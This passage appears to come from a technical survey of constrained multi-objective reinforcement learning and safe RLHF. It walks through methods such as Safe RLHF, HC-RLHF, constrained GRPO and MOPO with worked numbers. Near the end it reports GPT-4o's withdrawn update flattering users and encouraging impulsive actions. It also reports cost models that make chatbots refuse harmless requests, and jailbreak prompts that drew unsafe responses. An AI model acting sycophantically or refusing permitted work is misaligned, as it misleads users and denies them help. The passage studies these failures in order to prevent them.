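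This method replaces the multiplier with two settings the designer must choose, the strength of the penalty and the size of the bonus. In tests with two simulated robots, a small bonus led to higher rewards but frequent violations. Hazra and colleagues state that the method solves the original problem exactly if the penalty is at least as strong as the largest correct multiplier, but this isn't true for the delivery robot. With a penalty strength of 2 and a bonus setting of 0.5, the best policy has an average harm of 1.8 and a delivery value of 7.06, because the bonus rewards staying below the limit. Some designers would welcome that margin, but it lowers the delivery value.

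### Stating requirements as frequencies

With adjustable multipliers, the designer no longer has to choose weights but still has to choose limits. Roy and colleagues make this easier by using only indicator costs, which are 1 at any step where a given behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the share of steps with that behaviour, so the designer can set a limit such as "in lava at most 1% of the time" without first training an agent to see what costs are typical.

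An indicator is also easy to reverse. To require a behaviour instead of limiting it, the designer counts the steps where it doesn't occur. Changing a penalty into a bonus in an ordinary reward can have side effects, because an agent may end a run early to avoid penalties or prolong it to collect bonuses.

Indicators are simple, but an indicator for speeding doesn't distinguish between slightly too fast and far too fast. The limit also applies to the average, so an agent that spends one run in a hundred entirely in lava could meet the 1% limit if all runs are equally long. A designer who cares about the worst runs has to count runs instead of steps.

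Roy and colleagues also changed the training algorithm in two ways to handle many limits at once.

**Normalised multipliers.** If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, the ordinary multiplier keeps growing and eventually disrupts the learning. Roy and colleagues instead make all the weights, including the main reward's, add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(a_0) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

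The algorithm adjusts the numbers z_k. The number a_0 belongs to the main reward, which gets the leftover weight, λ_0. Dividing a normalised multiplier by λ_0 gives its weight relative to the main reward. For the delivery robot, weights of 4/7 on harm and 3/7 on delivery value give a ratio of 4/3, so one unit of harm counts as much as 4/3 units of delivery value.

In one test, an agent trained for 7.5 million steps under an impossible requirement, never to touch the ground, before a feasible one replaced it. The agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed with ordinary multipliers, but learning remained stable with normalised ones.

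**The bootstrap constraint.** After normalising, several unmet requirements can take nearly all the weight and leave almost none for the main task. Roy and colleagues therefore add success at the main task as another requirement, such as reaching the goal in 99% of runs. Success is rare at first, so this signal alone teaches the agent little. The main reward gives the agent credit for getting closer to the goal, so the algorithm also applies the success requirement's multiplier to that reward whenever the multiplier is larger than λ_0.

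A designer with a baseline could set the success requirement at the baseline's success rate. The main task would then have the same protection as everything else. Roy and colleagues chose fixed rates without using a baseline.

### The video-game tasks

Roy and colleagues at the games company Ubisoft tested the method on navigation by computer-controlled characters. In the smaller environment, Arena, the agent was allowed to be off the ground at most 40% of the time and to look away from a marker at most 10% of the time. It was allowed to be in lava, over the speed limit or low on energy at most 1% of the time each. When trained with any one of these requirements alone, the agent learned to meet it and reach the goal. The table shows the results with all five.

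| Training method | Meets the five requirements | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No requirements | No | Yes |
| Five requirements | Yes | No |
| Five requirements plus success | Yes | Yes |
| Five requirements plus success as a bootstrap constraint | Yes | Yes, and learns much faster |

The second row shows that training with multipliers can produce a policy that meets the requirements but is useless. The agent settled on a trivial behaviour that met all five, and it couldn't improve without temporarily breaking some of them. The success requirement gave it an incentive to do so. In this case, the method worked partly because it tolerated violations during training.

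The larger environment, OpenWorld, has mountains, buildings and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. Here the agent had four behavioural requirements and had to reach the goal in at least 80% of runs. It managed this, but needed up to 50 million training steps, compared with 10 million for the five requirements in Arena.

These results are good evidence that limits can save a designer effort. When the same group searched over hand-tuned weights for three requirements, none of the 343 agents it trained worked, while the new method handled five requirements with rates the designer could state directly. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because each agent in the search trained for only 3 million steps, and the bootstrap constraint gave the new method extra help with the main task.

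This approach also replaces some tuning of the reward with tuning of the algorithm. The learning rate for the multipliers was 0.03 in Arena and 0.00005 in OpenWorld, a 600-fold difference. In early experiments, updating the multipliers very often with data from older policies made them overshoot. These settings are probably easier to adjust than reward weights, since they don't change what the designer is asking for, but a bad choice can still ruin a training run.

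### Improving on a policy trained with a heuristic reward

The limits described so far have been fixed numbers. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) instead requires the new policy to do at least as well as another policy that is also still learning.

Their method, HEPO, addresses a common problem in robotics. The reward that the designer cares about, such as whether the robot opened the cabinet, may come too rarely to learn from. Designers therefore add a heuristic reward, a form of shaping, with terms such as the distance between the hand and the handle, but the robot may then pursue the heuristic at the expense of the task. If J is the return on the task reward and H is the return on the heuristic reward, HEPO solves

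maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. This is a non-degradation requirement with no allowance, and it protects only the task reward, not the shaping.

In each round, HEPO does the following:

1. Collect half of the runs with the new policy and half with the heuristic policy.
2. Train the new policy on (1 + α) times the task reward plus the heuristic reward, using all the runs.
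3. Train the heuristic policy on the heuristic reward, also using all the runs.
4. Lower the multiplier α if the new policy is ahead on the task, and raise it if the new policy is behind.

For step 4, the algorithm uses the performance difference lemma, which also connects advantages to returns in Multi-objective SPIBB. Because the policies share their data, training two needs no more runs than training one.

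Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks with heuristic rewards that experts had carefully engineered. A HEPO policy had a 62% chance of beating one trained on the heuristic alone, with a confidence interval entirely above 50%. Adding the task reward to the heuristic reward did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, as did several other methods for combining them.

The advantage of 62% to 38% is modest. Despite the requirement, the new policy often did no better than the policy it was compared with. Some of this is due to chance, since the comparison includes heuristic policies from other training runs. But HEPO also enforces its requirement only through the multiplier, without a final test, and Lee and colleagues don't prove that it converges to the best policy.

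The gain was larger with rewards written by less experienced people. Lee and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. The students could train a policy, watch videos of it and revise the reward, but they had little time. One group used HEPO for these trials and the other used PPO, a standard algorithm. The researchers then ran both algorithms on all 12 final rewards. With the best and worst quarters of runs left out, HEPO averaged 0.94 and PPO averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is PPO's result with the expert's reward. HEPO was significantly better with 9 of the 12 rewards.

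The students made typical mistakes. Some chose poor weights, such as 1 instead of 7.5 for a penalty on the robot's movements. Two got the sign of the distance term wrong, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. Because real people wrote these rewards, the results are unusually direct evidence that a requirement can protect a designer from a badly written reward.

This comparison covers only one task, and it doesn't show how much the requirement itself contributed. HEPO trains on both the task reward and the heuristic, while standard training used the heuristic alone. The results don't include training on a simple sum of the two rewards, which would have separated the effect of the requirement from the effect of adding the task reward.

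When Lee and colleagues replaced the heuristic baseline policy with one trained only on the task reward, results on three test tasks became notably worse, sometimes worse than those of the heuristic alone. The task-only policy was weak, so the requirement to do at least as well was easy to meet.

### Combining signals that have different scales

Adjusting multipliers becomes harder when the training algorithm rescales the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is popular for training large models, samples several attempts at the same task and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds limits to this method, again using indicator costs and normalised multipliers.

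The algorithm can combine the reward and costs into one number and then rescale it, or rescale each signal separately and then combine them. Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group, a cost has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The multipliers give the reward a weight of 0.8 and the cost a weight of 0.2. If the algorithm combines first, the effective weights on the rescaled signals are 0.62 and 0.78, so the cost has more influence than the reward. If it rescales first, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

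Girgis and colleagues prove that combining the signals before rescaling them also links the multipliers. All the signals are then divided by the same number, which depends on every multiplier, so raising the multiplier on one limit also changes the influence of the others. They recommend rescaling the signals before combining them.

However, within a single group, combining first keeps the same balance between reward and costs as the ordinary Lagrangian method, because it divides everything by the same number. Rescaling first changes that balance, and a multiplier then no longer measures how much reward a unit of cost offsets in the original units. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, so the case for it depends mainly on the experiments.

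In a gridworld with lava and a battery, rescaling first gave more consistent results across five training runs, and the agent used the 1% of violations it was allowed. Combining first pushed violations almost to zero early in training and kept them there, which is more cautious than the designer asked for.

The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan routes for a car. The main objective covered progress and comfort, and the model had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The overall score in the table combines these measures, and the last four columns cover only real scenes.

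| Method | Overall score: real / synthetic scenes | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.651 / 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.836 |
| Best fixed weights | 0.623 / 0.385 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 / 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 0.743 / 0.436 | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.868 |
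| Constrained GRPO, rescaling first | 0.774 / 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 |

All three methods with multipliers scored much higher overall on real scenes than the best fixed weights. The method that rescales first scored highest there, while PPO, which trains an extra network to estimate values, was slightly ahead on synthetic scenes. No method met all three 99% limits on these difficult test scenes.

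A designer who took the original model as the baseline might also choose a different method. Rescaling first made the car safer but reduced its progress, so it would fail a requirement that no objective get worse at all. Combining first is the only method in the table that did at least as well as the original model in every column for real scenes, though it was only barely better on collisions. On synthetic scenes, it was slightly worse on driving direction (86.6% compared with 86.9%).

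The researchers also trained models to solve school maths problems in as few words as possible, with requirements on correctness and format. Rescaling first gave more correct answers than combining first at all three model sizes. The difference was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model, which got 88.7% right with rescaling first and 73.1% with combining first. However, combining first shortened this model's answers much more, to about 120 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 257. PPO with multipliers was slightly more accurate at this size, at 89.1%, but used 328 tokens. It did much worse with the two smaller models.

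### Avoiding violations throughout learning

None of these methods guarantees that the limits are met during learning. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves such a guarantee for problems with finite numbers of states and actions and runs of a fixed length. The learner must start with a policy that is strictly within every limit, and must know that policy's costs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it then runs has an expected cost within the limits.

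The algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, which encourages it to explore, and costs pessimistically. Before each run, it works out a promising candidate policy and the highest cost that this candidate could plausibly have. If that cost is above the limit, the algorithm follows the known safe policy with probability

(candidate's highest plausible cost − limit) / (candidate's highest plausible cost − safe policy's cost)

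and otherwise follows the candidate. With several limits, it uses the largest of these probabilities.

Suppose the slow route is known to cause no harm, and the delivery robot's pessimistic estimate of the fast route's harm is 5. To keep average harm within a limit of 2, the robot takes the slow route with probability (5 − 2) / (5 − 0) = 0.6 and the fast route with probability 0.4. Its average harm would be 2 if the pessimistic estimate were right, but the fast route's true harm is 4, so the average is 1.6.

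"Zero violation" therefore means only that the average harm, taken over the robot's random choice of route, stays within the limit. The robot still takes the fast route on 40% of trips and causes a harm of 4 each time, so the guarantee doesn't help a designer who needs every trip to stay within the limit. The paper's version for individual steps has the same restriction, because it limits the expected cost at each step.

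The safe policy also needs a comfortable margin. If the robot's only known safe policy has a harm of 1.8, it must follow that policy about 94% of the time and can try the fast route on only 6% of trips. In the paper's error bound, halving the margin quadruples the main term, and compensating for that takes 16 times as many runs. A very small allowance therefore allows little exploration when the baseline is the safe policy.

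The paper also relaxes the conditions. If the learner has a safe policy but doesn't know its costs, it can first run that policy until it is clear that the costs are below the limits, and still never break them. With two limits, a million planned runs, a 5% failure probability and a margin of a tenth of the largest possible cost, the bound on this stage is about 15,000 runs before exploration starts. If the learner has no safe policy, it has to look for one and will break the limits along the way, but the total violation stays below a fixed amount however long the training continues.

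The algorithm averages how often its policies visit each state and take each action there, then builds a single policy from these frequencies. This policy also meets the limits, so the designer doesn't have to store a mixture of policies. A second version of the algorithm explores before the designer chooses any weights. The designer can then try different weights, and the algorithm computes a safe policy for each without further trials.

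These results are theoretical, with no experiments, and the proofs don't cover neural networks or tasks like Arena, where positions and speeds vary continuously. For such tasks, a designer who can't accept violations has to train in a simulator and test the final policy before using it.

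## Applying the requirements to language models

A company that retrains a chatbot already has a baseline, the model it started from. It usually wants the new model to meet several goals, such as giving more helpful answers without giving more harmful ones. Here the prompt is the state, a whole response is the action and the language model is the policy. Most of this work treats each response as a complete run, so an objective is the average score of a model's responses.

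Testing is easier than with hospital records because both models can answer the same prompts, so nobody has to estimate what a new policy would have done. But the scores are usually proxies for human judgements, produced by another model trained to imitate them.

### How language models learn from human preferences

Developers usually start with a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

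P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The best response to a prompt also stays the same, but this shift does affect a limit such as "average cost at most 0", because human comparisons alone can't determine where zero is.

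### Separating helpfulness from harm

Asking people which response is better overall makes them weigh helpfulness against harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The workers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Agreement between workers was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

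The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harm rankings and safety labels train a cost model. Training on the safety labels pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it, so that zero separates the two. The language model is then trained to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below zero, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

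Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. Under the average limit, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9.

Researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds. From the second round, they also looked for prompts that drew harmful responses from the model and added them to the training data. On the evaluation prompts, people labelled 53% of the original model's responses harmful but only 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model much more helpful. The new data probably contributed to this improvement along with the limit. The original model also had a lot of room to improve because so many of its responses were harmful.

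The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5 improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better, but their improvements were still smaller than Safe RLHF's.

In theory, the right fixed weight should do as well as the adjustable one. The delivery robot had several equally good policies at the correct penalty, but here the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model removes such ties. A finer search might therefore have found a fixed weight that matched Safe RLHF, though the multiplier makes that search unnecessary.

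### Making the limit relative to the starting model

Safe RLHF's limit is absolute. A designer who wants a non-degradation requirement can restate it as

average of (cost of the new model's response − cost of the starting model's response) ≤ ζ

where both models answer the same prompts and ζ is the allowance. The table gives an invented example with two prompts. The lower half adds 4 to the cost of every response to prompt B, which doesn't change any prediction about which response people would choose.

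| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model's cost | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| New model's cost | −3 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Difference | −1 | −0.5 | **−0.75** |
| Starting model's cost, after adding 4 on B | −2 | 5 | 1.5 |
| New model's cost, after adding 4 on B | −3 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Difference | −1 | −0.5 | **−0.75** |

The new model meets the relative limit in both halves but meets the absolute limit of zero only in the upper half. The prompts have to be the same, or a model could appear to improve just by receiving more prompts like A.

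The designer can protect helpfulness in the same way, by requiring that the average reward fall by no more than an allowance. Safe RLHF has no such requirement. It maximises helpfulness within the cost limit, so a very strict limit could produce a model that refuses most requests.

A relative limit would not have been enough for Alpaca-7B, because a new model could have met it while still giving harmful responses half the time. A developer with a poor starting model also needs an absolute limit, preferably on a measure with a clear meaning, such as the share of responses that people label harmful.

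### Adding a held-out test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* combines Safe RLHF with the Seldonian framework's split between training data and test data. The method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ 0.

The extra term makes the candidate more likely to pass the later test. K depends on the failure probability δ, the number of responses in each training batch and the size of the test set.

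The candidate then answers 4,000 held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. The candidate passes if a t-test puts the upper bound on the average cost at or below zero. The researchers set δ to 0.1.

The training limit is much stricter than the test. A candidate's measured average has to be only about 0.02 standard deviations below zero to pass the test with 4,000 prompts. With the researchers' settings and a batch of 128 responses, for example, the training limit would require it to be about 0.5 standard deviations below zero. A candidate that meets the training limit is therefore very likely to pass the test.

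The researchers trained three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. For the two larger ones, they used GPT-4o mini to compare responses to 100 new prompts. The table shows how often it rated HC-RLHF's response better than, tied with or worse than the other model's.

| HC-RLHF compared with | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, starting model | 87 / 2 / 11 | 85 / 8 / 7 |
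| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, starting model | 87 / 1 / 12 | 81 / 8 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Safe RLHF | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

The comparisons with the starting model are the most relevant to a non-degradation requirement, and the new models clearly did better in them on both objectives. The advantage over Safe RLHF is less certain. Excluding ties, if the two Llama models were equally good, a gap as large as 55 to 30 would occur by chance about 1% of the time, and one as large as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time.

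The gain in helpfulness over Safe RLHF is also surprising, because a stricter cost limit can't raise the best achievable reward. The gain may come from the training algorithm, since HC-RLHF used a variant of REINFORCE, which is simpler than the PPO that Dai and colleagues used.

### What the guarantee covers

HC-RLHF's guarantee limits the cost model's average score rather than harm itself. Training rewards the language model for producing low-scoring responses, including any harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal this problem because the test uses the same cost model. A test with human labels, or with a cost model trained on separate data, would be more convincing.

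The cost model's errors can be large. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) used Safe RLHF's cost model to score a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts. The cost model marked 94 responses as safe, and human experts agreed about 86 of them. Pandit and colleagues' own classifier marked 786 as safe, and the experts confirmed 714, so the cost model had wrongly flagged more than 600 safe responses. One of these answered a novelist's question about picking a lock by suggesting calling a locksmith.

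Pandit and colleagues give two explanations. The cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal. It also learns from more comparisons than labels, since five responses to a prompt give ten pairs but only five safety labels. A safe response can therefore get a cost above zero if it loses its comparisons with even safer ones.

Dai and colleagues had found that their cost models classified between 85% and 96% of test responses correctly. The prompts may explain the large difference, since Pandit and colleagues deliberately included sensitive words in harmless contexts. Most of the errors they found would make a language model too cautious, but a cost model that relies on keywords can also miss harmful responses that don't contain them.

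The researchers trained HC-RLHF's version of the cost model only on comparisons, leaving out the safety labels, so a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and harmful responses. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met every limit they tried, down to −12, with one run per limit, so a limit of zero was evidently easy to meet in that case. Testing the trained model's cost against the starting model's would avoid the arbitrary zero.

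It would also specify the fallback. A developer whose candidate model fails may go back to the starting model. The starting model always meets a limit defined relative to its own performance, but it can break an absolute limit.

The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts will resemble the test prompts, as the researchers acknowledge. But people who want harmful answers will look for prompts that produce them, and an average over ordinary prompts can't rule out unsafe responses to those. When Pandit and colleagues gave a Safe RLHF model 120 "jailbreak" prompts, written to get around its safety training, their classifier judged 98 of the responses unsafe.

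The researchers ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training prompts each time, and it never returned a model that broke the limit. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence, which is just below the permitted 10%. But the researchers drew all the training sets from the same data, so the runs varied less than they would have with 30 fresh datasets.

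Every candidate in these runs also passed the test, so the result supports the pessimistic training limit but provides no evidence that the test can reject a bad model. An experiment with candidates close to the limit would be more informative.

Newer theoretical work addresses other gaps in Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues' method handles only single responses, but *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers continuing conversations and learns from human comparisons without fitting a reward model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the final policy, not just for the average of the policies produced during training.

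Methods that learn without a reward model may collect feedback on slightly altered policies, which could expose the people giving feedback to harmful responses. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every policy used during training, including the altered ones, to meet the harm limits. Constrained GRPO also trains language models under limits but does not have this requirement.

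### Limiting win rates instead of scores

A designer can avoid the problem of an arbitrary zero by setting limits on comparisons directly. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, define a policy's win rate on an objective as the probability that people prefer its response to one from a comparison policy. Their method, MOPO, maximises the win rate on a primary objective, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, while requiring

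win rate on objective k ≥ b_k

for every other objective.

If the comparison policy is the baseline, a limit of one half means "no worse than the baseline", because any policy wins half the time against itself (counting ties as half a win). If the reference model is also the baseline, the best policy's win rate on the primary objective is also at least one half, since keeping the baseline is always an option. These limits have no units, so the designer can use the same number for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness.

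However, a win rate ignores how much better or worse a response is. A new model that is slightly less harmful on 60% of prompts and far more harmful on the other 40% has a win rate of 60%. The earlier argument about weights still applies, but only to weighted sums of win rates, so average harm could still rise.

Win rates can also go round in circles. In this invented example, each model answers three prompts and a higher score is better.

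| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Win rate against the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |
| First replacement | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Second replacement | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Third replacement | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2/3 |

Each replacement beats the previous model on two prompts out of three, yet the last one is worse than the original on every prompt. Comparing every new model with the original prevents this, as it does when allowances add up. With average scores instead, the first two replacements would have tied with the original and the third would have failed.

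Agnihotri and colleagues' practical algorithm resets each limit at regular intervals instead of enforcing a fixed limit of one half. Each new limit is a fraction of the level that an earlier version of the policy achieved, and that version also becomes the new reference model. With a fraction of 0.9, for example, five resets could let a win rate fall from 50% to about 30% in the worst case. Their experiments therefore don't test a requirement that the model never get worse than it was at the start.

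The results show how training on one objective can damage others. The researchers compared training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a single score with training it by several methods that use all three. The table shows some of the results, on a normalised scale where higher is better.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
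| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| PARM, which takes the user's weights as input | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO was better than PARM on helpfulness and humour but worse on harmlessness, so neither dominates the other. The comparison doesn't include the starting model's scores, which a designer would need in order to check whether either method made the model worse on any objective.

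### Fixed penalties as a looser alternative

Some methods penalise poor results on secondary objectives but don't enforce limits. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to choose examples to add to a language model's prompt, in order to change the model's answer to one factual question. They left the language model itself unchanged. The program gets a reward when the model gives the new answer. It gets one fixed penalty if the model fails on a paraphrase of the question and another if the model's answer about a neighbouring fact changes.

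On Llama 3.2-3B, success at changing the answer rose to 91.1%, from 87.1% with the best earlier reinforcement learning method, which rewarded only the new answer. The share of neighbouring facts preserved rose from 41.0% to 63.4%, but success on paraphrases fell from 79.1% to 77.7%. This result would fail a strict requirement to do no worse than the earlier method on any objective, but would pass if the requirement allowed a loss of two percentage points. Many designers would accept such a small loss for the other gains, which is a good reason to set an allowance in advance.

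Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is above the limit. This is closer to a real requirement. For the delivery robot with a harm limit of 2, any such penalty above 4/3 per unit makes the best mixture of routes optimal, whereas a penalty on all harm does not. The designer still has to choose a large enough penalty but doesn't need the exact value.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

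In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can easily happen in a weighted sum. If the primary signal has half the total weight and the designer adds a new signal with the same weight, the primary signal's share falls to a third even though its weight hasn't changed.

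Before the update's release, evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet none of the evaluations used for release decisions measured it.

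The update would probably also have passed a non-degradation requirement on the existing evaluations. User ratings are a proxy that flattery can raise, so requiring them not to fall would not have helped. The company needed to make avoiding sycophancy a separate objective, with the model already in use as the baseline. It also needed to apply the requirement to the complete update, because several changes that each cause a small, acceptable loss can together cause a large one.

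OpenAI has given no figures for how much sycophancy rose, so outsiders can't tell what allowance would have caught it. After the withdrawal, the company said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality, even when user tests look good and the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. These changes make more qualities count in release decisions, but they don't commit OpenAI to making each new model at least as good as the last on every one.
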